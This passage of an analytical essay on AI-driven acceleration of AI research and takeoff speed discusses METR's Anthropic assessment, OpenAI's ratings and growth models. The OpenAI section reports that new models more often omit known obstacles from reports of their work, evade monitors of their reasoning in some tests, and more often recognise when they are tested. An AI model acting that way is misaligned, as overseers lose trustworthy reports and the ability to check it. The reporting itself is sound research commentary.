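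METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them could make its progress look too slow. Neither figure is therefore clearly the better estimate.

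The newest scores come from models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), a commentary on the assessment, thezvi attributes the rise from an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to the current 1.9 to these internal models. But thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

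A one-time jump and a lasting change of pace have different implications for self-improvement. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, jumps by 6 when a developer releases a larger model, and then rises 24 points a year. In the year starting with the jump, it gains 30 points, twice the old rate, but its lasting pace is 1.6 times the old one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a similar pattern fits well, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay acknowledges that METR's results count against a jump with no acceleration.

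### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to have diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute. If compute growth didn't speed up, some other input probably grew a great deal, and work done by AI is an obvious candidate.

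The team tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace has doubled, other causes account for 20% of the increase, so the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old one, the same share implies that AI multiplied it by about 1.3. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

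One such cause may be reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that change. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

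This is a serious alternative, and METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic caught up on one training method, the pace should stay at roughly double the old rate, whereas if AI assistance is responsible, it should keep increasing as the assistants improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours AI assistance as the explanation, but the record since October 2025 is short.

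#### What employees and the company report

Anthropic's employees describe far larger effects. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they gave a few months earlier for another model, Claude Mythos 5.

A 12-fold gain in productivity needn't make research 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time on a project goes to staff work and the other half to waiting for experiments. If staff work 12 times as fast and the experiments take as long as before, the project speeds up by a factor of

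1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

Even if staff work took no time, the project would only be twice as fast. So the employees' answers are compatible with METR's estimate but don't confirm it, because nobody knows how the time is really divided or how accurate the answers are.

METR had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found its staff survey too small and too coarse. It also cited earlier research in which people struggled to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

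Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's by August, though its public report did not make this clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

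Anthropic also reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Extending this trend, a forecaster quoted by thezvi expects Claude to lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model may also take over the easier work first, leaving the parts that are hardest to automate.

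#### Assistance to people

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR found AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

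The assessment is therefore evidence for a research loop that includes people. It supports part of Good's argument, because better models seem to help people produce better models sooner. It doesn't show how fast the loop would run without people, or whether it would run at all. If an assistant does 90% of the work on every project, projects can go much faster, but the loop still stops when nobody does the other 10%.

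Full automation isn't necessary for a large effect, though. In its May review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it. By November, METR considered this more than a theoretical concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

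### The evidence behind METR's conclusions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining what drives the acceleration would have given competitors a roadmap and increased the risk.

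METR could still say where the redactions affected its conclusions and publish its overall judgements about risk. But METR acknowledges that readers have to take those judgements largely on trust, and that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

thezvi takes the published figures to be the part of the argument that METR was allowed to show, with a stronger argument behind them. That may be right, since METR had not expected a substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the internal data. But members of the team still disagreed with one another after seeing the same data, so it evidently did not settle the matter.

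#### Bottlenecks

METR found no evidence that limits on training compute, compute for experiments, data or new ideas for algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This matters for recursive self-improvement because one scarce input can hold back the loop even when every other part gets faster. In the project with equal time for staff work and experiments, for example, waiting for experiments capped the speedup at a factor of two.

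This is also one of the findings METR is least confident in. The team changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it warns that it may have missed important ones. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning. Some bottlenecks may also be hard to foresee. For instance, a shortage of computing power for experiments may cause little delay while people write code slowly, but it can become the main limit once AI writes the code quickly.

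#### Tasks with clear answers

AECI measures well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Reinforcement learning with an outside checker also works best on these tasks. A developer that gets better at this training could therefore raise its models' scores quickly while their ability to choose research questions or interpret surprising results improves less. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. It may also have underestimated it, according to METR, because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical impact.

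Data from other companies gives some reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark-based forecasts of task horizons with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A model's task horizon is the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Naam finds that real work is messier than benchmark tasks and that models manage much shorter tasks in practice. OpenAI's internal horizon for tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than influential forecasts implied.

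Naam's argument doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because he uses little data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures. The two findings could both be true, since an assistant that reliably completes hour-long tasks can save researchers a great deal of time even if it fails at week-long ones. But a system working without people would have to manage the longer tasks itself, or break them into short ones and notice when a step has gone wrong. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against a self-improvement loop that runs without people than against AI doubling the pace of research with people's help.

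### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

On 17 November 2026, less than two weeks after METR's assessment, OpenAI published safety information for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released to the public.

The rating comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which capabilities need extra safeguards. Under the April 2025 version, a model is rated High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

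The next level in the framework, Critical, is close to what Good described. It requires fully automated AI research. Possible signs of this are an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, or an improvement equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI has not given Astra this rating, so its classification is consistent with METR's picture of AI as an assistant to researchers.

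The system card uses one group of evaluations to decide whether a model reaches High and another for additional information. These evaluations are evidence of what a model can do on set tasks, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's research has become. METR tried to measure that kind of speedup at Anthropic. A model could do well on every test and still speed up research only a little, because experiments take weeks or staff spend their time checking its work. OpenAI also rates its own product, although it has little obvious reason to exaggerate a rating that brings stricter safeguards.

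OpenAI added safeguards before it expanded Astra's internal use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments, and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

It found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This problem matters particularly for research because an experiment gives outside feedback only if its result reaches whoever decides what to do next. If an agent does ten training runs and reports only the one that worked, the report makes the method look much more reliable than it is, even though the measurement is correct. People can catch this by reading the logs, which takes time, but a system without people would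 need another way.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. If a model behaves differently under test, the evaluations behind its ratings also become harder to interpret.

### Two research papers, both rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) uses two case studies to test whether AI can carry a research project from question to finished result, which neither METR's assessment nor OpenAI's rating tests directly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both of the resulting papers. Another run on one of the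 questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

Using unpublished research was important because an agent that found the finished paper on the web could have copied its conclusions. Qwen's scores on MATH-500 were hard to interpret for a similar reason. The original authors were well placed to judge the work because they had thought about the same questions in detail.

Still, two projects are too few to show how often such agents would fail. The authors knew their own approach to the questions and may have been less receptive to a different one. Acceptance is also a demanding standard, since leading conferences in the field reject most submissions. And both models predate the newest ones that METR saw at Anthropic, so the result may already understate what AI can do.

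The result is informative because the engineering succeeded and the papers did not. An agent doing engineering gets frequent outside feedback, because the code runs or crashes and the error falls or rises. It has no comparable check for whether its question is interesting, whether it has left out the comparison that matters, or whether its experiments support its conclusion. In these two projects, people made those judgements after the work was finished. In a loop without people, the model would have to make them, which brings back the problem of a model judging its own answers.

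An AI system could still improve its successor to some extent without such judgement. It could try thousands of small changes to an existing training method and keep those that lower the error on unseen text, much as AlphaProof keeps the proofs that Lean accepts. This doesn't require writing papers that other researchers find convincing, so rejection by the original authors is weak evidence of how well an agent would do it. But somebody has to decide which measurements to improve and notice when better scores stop producing a better model, and at Anthropic people still make the most important contributions.

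## What a ceiling on self-training implies for takeoff speed

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, so that each rewrite makes it better at the next. He argued that this process should either fizzle out or explode, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. He considered earlier human progress different because "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry". A commenter replied that a person and their machines should count as one entity, and that people had been improving part of it all along.

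Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow far faster. But he doubted that one project could pull away from the rest of the world, because most progress comes from many small innovations made in many places. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later defined the gradual position in measurable terms in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it, so the world will already be changing quickly when the excellent one arrives. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than today's growth, which takes roughly two decades to double world output.

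*When Machines Improve Machines* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a later version of the argument for a fast takeoff, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argue that a machine improving itself also improves the intelligence that does the improving. Vinding contrasts this with a reply by the technologist Ramez Naam, who thinks the change is less radical than it sounds because engineers already use their latest technology to build the next generation of it.

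None of these positions requires a model to learn from its own unlabelled answers. Yudkowsky's AI redesigns itself, Hanson's innovations come from the whole economy, and Christiano's early systems contribute to research that people are still doing. A ceiling on self-training therefore affects takeoff only if it also limits these other routes or changes how quickly they start.

### Does a ceiling make takeoff gradual?

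Suppose label-free training adds 10 points to a model's score in the first round, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never total more than 20. In general, if the first gain is g and each later gain is q times the one before it, with q below 1, the ceiling on the total gain is g/(1 − q). If q is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 20 points to 100.

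Shrinking gains don't always add up to a limited total, though. If the gains are 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, although it takes 100 rounds to reach 52 points and 1,000 to reach 75. After three rounds, this series has gained 18.3 points and the halving series 17.5, so it would be hard to tell them apart in an experiment with only a few rounds. The collapses in majority-vote training are better evidence of a limit, because scores there fell instead of rising more slowly.

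Even a firm ceiling doesn't determine how long the gains take. In the halving series, 17.5 of the 20 points come in the first three rounds, which might take three days or three years. The height of the ceiling also matters. Suppose a model needs a score of 70 to do research without help. If it starts at 55, self-training can take it past 70, and it can then improve by doing research, but a model that starts at 45 would stop at 65 and still need help.

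So a ceiling alone doesn't imply a gradual takeoff. To support that conclusion, experiments would have to show that self-training stops well short of research ability even in models much larger than those tested so far. The other routes to better models would also have to be slow.

### Does the research loop make the ceiling irrelevant?

Recent arguments for a fast takeoff mostly rely on automated research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a laboratory whose AI systems do more than 100,000 times the work of its present few hundred researchers. Better algorithms already make computing power about three times as effective each year. He thinks automated researchers could make it more than 100,000 times as effective in one year, a gain that would take about ten years at the present rate.

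Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* presents a similar argument by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. He says that perhaps only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, but a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI that matched them. The article also cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

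Automated researchers would run experiments and could collect new data, so Zenil's argument about models that train only on their own outputs doesn't apply to them. This is a strong reason to think the ceiling matters less than it first appears. But the ceiling may still limit how good these systems become. If people can't supply enough good judgements about which questions are worth asking, and a model can't improve by judging itself, choosing research questions may remain slow.

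Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also doubts that progress on checkable tasks will bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires. He expects many copies of one model to converge on the same ideas because they share the same training. A laboratory running a million copies might therefore have the equivalent of far fewer than a million independent researchers.

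*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow abilities, so it could accelerate while AI improved much more slowly at work that is hard to check. However, a narrow system might also discover a method that improves AI's other abilities.

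AI systems' research judgement may already be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The claim that the ceiling doesn't matter would be stronger if independent tests showed this trend continuing and AI systems began choosing research directions that later proved fruitful.

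### When automated research would accelerate

Even fully automated research needn't produce the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled these two rates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

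Their model measures software quality by how much AI work a fixed amount of computing power can do. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality S is then proportional to E^r, where E is cumulative research effort.

To double S, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, the previous doubling has also doubled the workforce. The time each doubling takes, compared with the last, is therefore

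2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

This is 0.89 when r is 1.2, so the doublings speed up, and 1.19 when r is 0.8, so they slow down. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take from two starting speeds.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 6 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
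| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 3.3 months |

The starting speed matters about as much as r. If automation makes the first doubling take only a month, software improves a thousandfold in about two years even when r is 0.8 and progress is slowing down. If the first doubling takes six months, the same improvement takes about three years even when r is 1.2. Knowing whether r is below 1 or slightly above it therefore isn't enough to tell whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden.

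#### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson concluded from past software progress that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. When research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, one can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of quality by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume both tripled each year, which gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the point where the feedback just offsets diminishing returns.

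Other published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency from algorithms range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending on model scale and how much of the development process they cover. If research effort still triples each year, r ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. Growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, r is only about 0.7.

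### Is computing power for experiments the bottleneck?

In the model, doubling the AI workforce doubles research. In practice, researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

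How much this matters depends on how easily extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be the amount of work by researchers, human or AI, and C the computing power for experiments. A standard formula that gives the two equal weight is

research = (½·L^ρ + ½·C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

In the table, L and C both start at 1, and L increases while C stays fixed. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L·C.

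| σ | Research with 100 times as much work by researchers | Research with a million times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

If σ is well below 1, even a million times as many AI researchers would only double the pace of progress. If σ is 2, a shortage of computing power slows the researchers, but an intelligence explosion is still possible.

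In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for four AI companies, but two reasonable methods gave opposite answers. When they used the total computing power available for research, researchers' work appeared able to replace it readily. When they instead used how many experiments a company could run on models as large as the leading ones, computing power and researchers' work appeared to be complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

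The disagreement is partly about whether small experiments can replace ones near full size. If they can, better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips, and good judgement reduces the number they need. But if a result has to be tested near full size, experiments take more compute with each new generation of models.

There is some evidence that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which finds that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula

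capability = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 100, better algorithms help until A also reaches 100, and after that they add nothing. But past progress may have favoured large models only because developers expected to have more computing power. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that made better use of what they had.

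METR did not find that computing power would be a bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the pessimistic view, but METR has little confidence in the finding, and Anthropic's computing power is still growing. A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

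### Why the length of a cycle matters

When r is above 1, doubling times in Eth and Davidson's model shrink so quickly that software quality reaches infinity at a finite date. With an r of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, this happens after 55 months. Many researchers use such a curve to describe the earlier stages of an explosion, though they don't expect anything to become infinite.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating feedback as continuous. In reality, an AI system has to finish an improvement before the improvement can help with the next one. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If Aₙ is ability after n cycles and Tₙ is the length of cycle n, then

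Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

and the time taken is the sum of the Tₙ. If every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ability then can't become infinite by any date, however fast f grows.

Growth towards a vertical asymptote requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up without limit. Ord cites an old argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that if AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and then work twice as fast on the new ones, the next doublings take one year, six months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

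This restriction still allows a fast takeoff. Suppose every cycle takes six months and f(A) is A². Starting from 2, ability goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in two years. Ability never becomes infinite, but its growth is not gradual. Ord accepts that even a constant speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of ordinary progress without changing the shape of the curve.

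Ord thinks each cycle of self-improvement probably has a minimum length. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He suggests that growth might speed up as cycles shorten, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get much shorter, and finally level off.

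The levelling off could have several causes, including physical limits on computing, gaps in the training data and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. A ceiling on self-training could contribute to those weaknesses. The level at which growth stops matters as well as its speed, and Ord warns against assuming that every explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself.

His analysis also implies that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth would reach infinity unless we make strong assumptions, because the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. He still regards current feedback as some evidence, but thinks companies should also measure their generation times and how these are changing.

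(Ord uses the letter r too, for the exponent in the equation dA/dt = k·A^r. In that notation, Eth and Davidson's values of 1.2 and 0.8 become about 1.17 and 0.75. Both versions have their boundary at 1.)

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike the simple model, theirs doesn't assume that AI already does all the research. The condition is

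(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, as above, so the condition requires research productivity to double each time software efficiency doubles. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each such doubling adds about 4.5 points. Productivity must therefore rise by about 15% for each point on the index, and one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

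They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises productivity by about 48%, not the 100% needed.

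Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the effect per point is growing, which an average would not show. For example, if productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first 12 points and 2.67-fold over the last four, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the gain over those last four would be 28% per point. Their estimate therefore suggests that feedback was too weak over the whole period, but it does not rule out that feedback has since become strong enough.

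Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop is that weak, Cunningham and colleagues' formula implies that the same 16 points raised research productivity by only about 30% to 60%. Naam still expects rapid progress, but he thinks that improvements get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

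The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion. He also doubts that the answer matters much, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" even without one. His point about how capable AI will become is fair, but a slower takeoff would give people more time to test systems and correct mistakes.

Productivity is the most uncertain part of these estimates. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code merged per person that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. If research as a whole had become exactly twice as productive over those 16 points, the loop would be about 3.6 times too weak, which is between the other two estimates. But individual gains may not carry over to the whole company.

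### What METR's findings add

In November, after Cunningham et al. and Naam had published their estimates, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. This doesn't directly contradict the estimates, because Anthropic's spending and computing power were still growing, so the acceleration may not be self-sustaining.

Still, the finding may imply a larger change in research than the headline suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year training compute has grown four- to fivefold and algorithms have become three times as efficient. On those figures, algorithms supplied about 42 of every 100 points of progress and computing power supplied the other 58. If progress has doubled to 200 points and computing power still supplies 58, algorithms must supply 142, or 3.4 times as much as before. This assumes that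 the industry figures apply to Anthropic and that its benchmark scores reflect both kinds of progress equally.

METR's doubts about its index and about the slow growth before October 2025 weaken that conclusion. The employees said their own productivity had doubled between the last two models they rated. If research productivity had doubled too, and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher, the feedback would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, which would strengthen the conclusion. But METR considers the employees' answers very weak evidence, partly because they put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

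Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes another objection, that spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding that the growth of training compute didn't speed up is only a partial answer, because a company also pays for experiments and running its AI agents. If progress depends on ever faster growth in that spending, it will slow when money or chips run short.

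Some readers of the assessment think a fast takeoff is close. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That makes AI assistance a more likely cause but doesn't show that each gain will produce a larger one.

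The acceleration came sooner than many people expected. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%. A doubling of benchmark progress by October 2026 is a different event, but it makes those forecasts look cautious.

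So far, events have followed the order that Christiano expected, with AI that partly speeds up research arriving before AI that can do it alone. This is evidence against a takeoff that begins suddenly when AI contributes almost nothing to research, but the later stages could still follow quickly. A clearer test of self-sustaining feedback would be whether progress kept accelerating after growth in computing power and staff had stopped speeding up.

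### Could cheap elicitation make progress jumpier?

A ceiling limits the total gain from self-training, but the gains below it may still come suddenly. Suppose better pretraining raises what a model could do with ideal elicitation by 10 points a year, while the ability people can use stays 40 points lower. If someone then finds a training method that uses little compute and closes half the gap in a month, usable ability jumps by 20 points, or two years of ordinary progress, and then goes back to rising by 10 points a year.

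Even after training, the models that Yue and colleagues tested often failed on a single try at hard problems that their base models could solve within hundreds of tries. Developers could apply a successful label-free method to many models quickly, because it needs no new answers from people.

But low cost can also make progress smoother. If developers apply the best elicitation methods to every new model before release, little unused ability builds up. For ability to jump, something must have kept it unused until then, such as nobody having discovered the right method. Reasoning training may have been such a method, if nostalgebraist is right that it doubled the pace of progress at OpenAI in 2024, although that training relied heavily on checkable answers.

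Cunningham and colleagues expect automated research to produce similar "growth spurts". Suppose overall efficiency A depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If both processes start at an efficiency of 1, overall efficiency is 0.5. If AI makes the second process 100 times as efficient but can't improve the first, overall efficiency nearly doubles to 0.99, and further gains in the second process add almost nothing. A single process can also have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

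They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and give elicitation as one example. Early automated research might therefore make the easy gains quickly and then slow down. To anyone watching only the first few months, the early progress could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. It could also lead to one if it made AI good enough to improve the process that had been holding it back.

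Developers could find out by comparing each new model's single-answer accuracy with what its base model achieves over many samples. A wide and growing gap would make a jump possible, and a sharp rise in single-answer accuracy without a better base model would show that one had happened. If the gap stayed small from one generation to the next, elicitation would probably add little to the speed of takeoff. Public benchmark scores can't show whether the possible jump at Claude Mythos came from better elicitation or a more capable base model.
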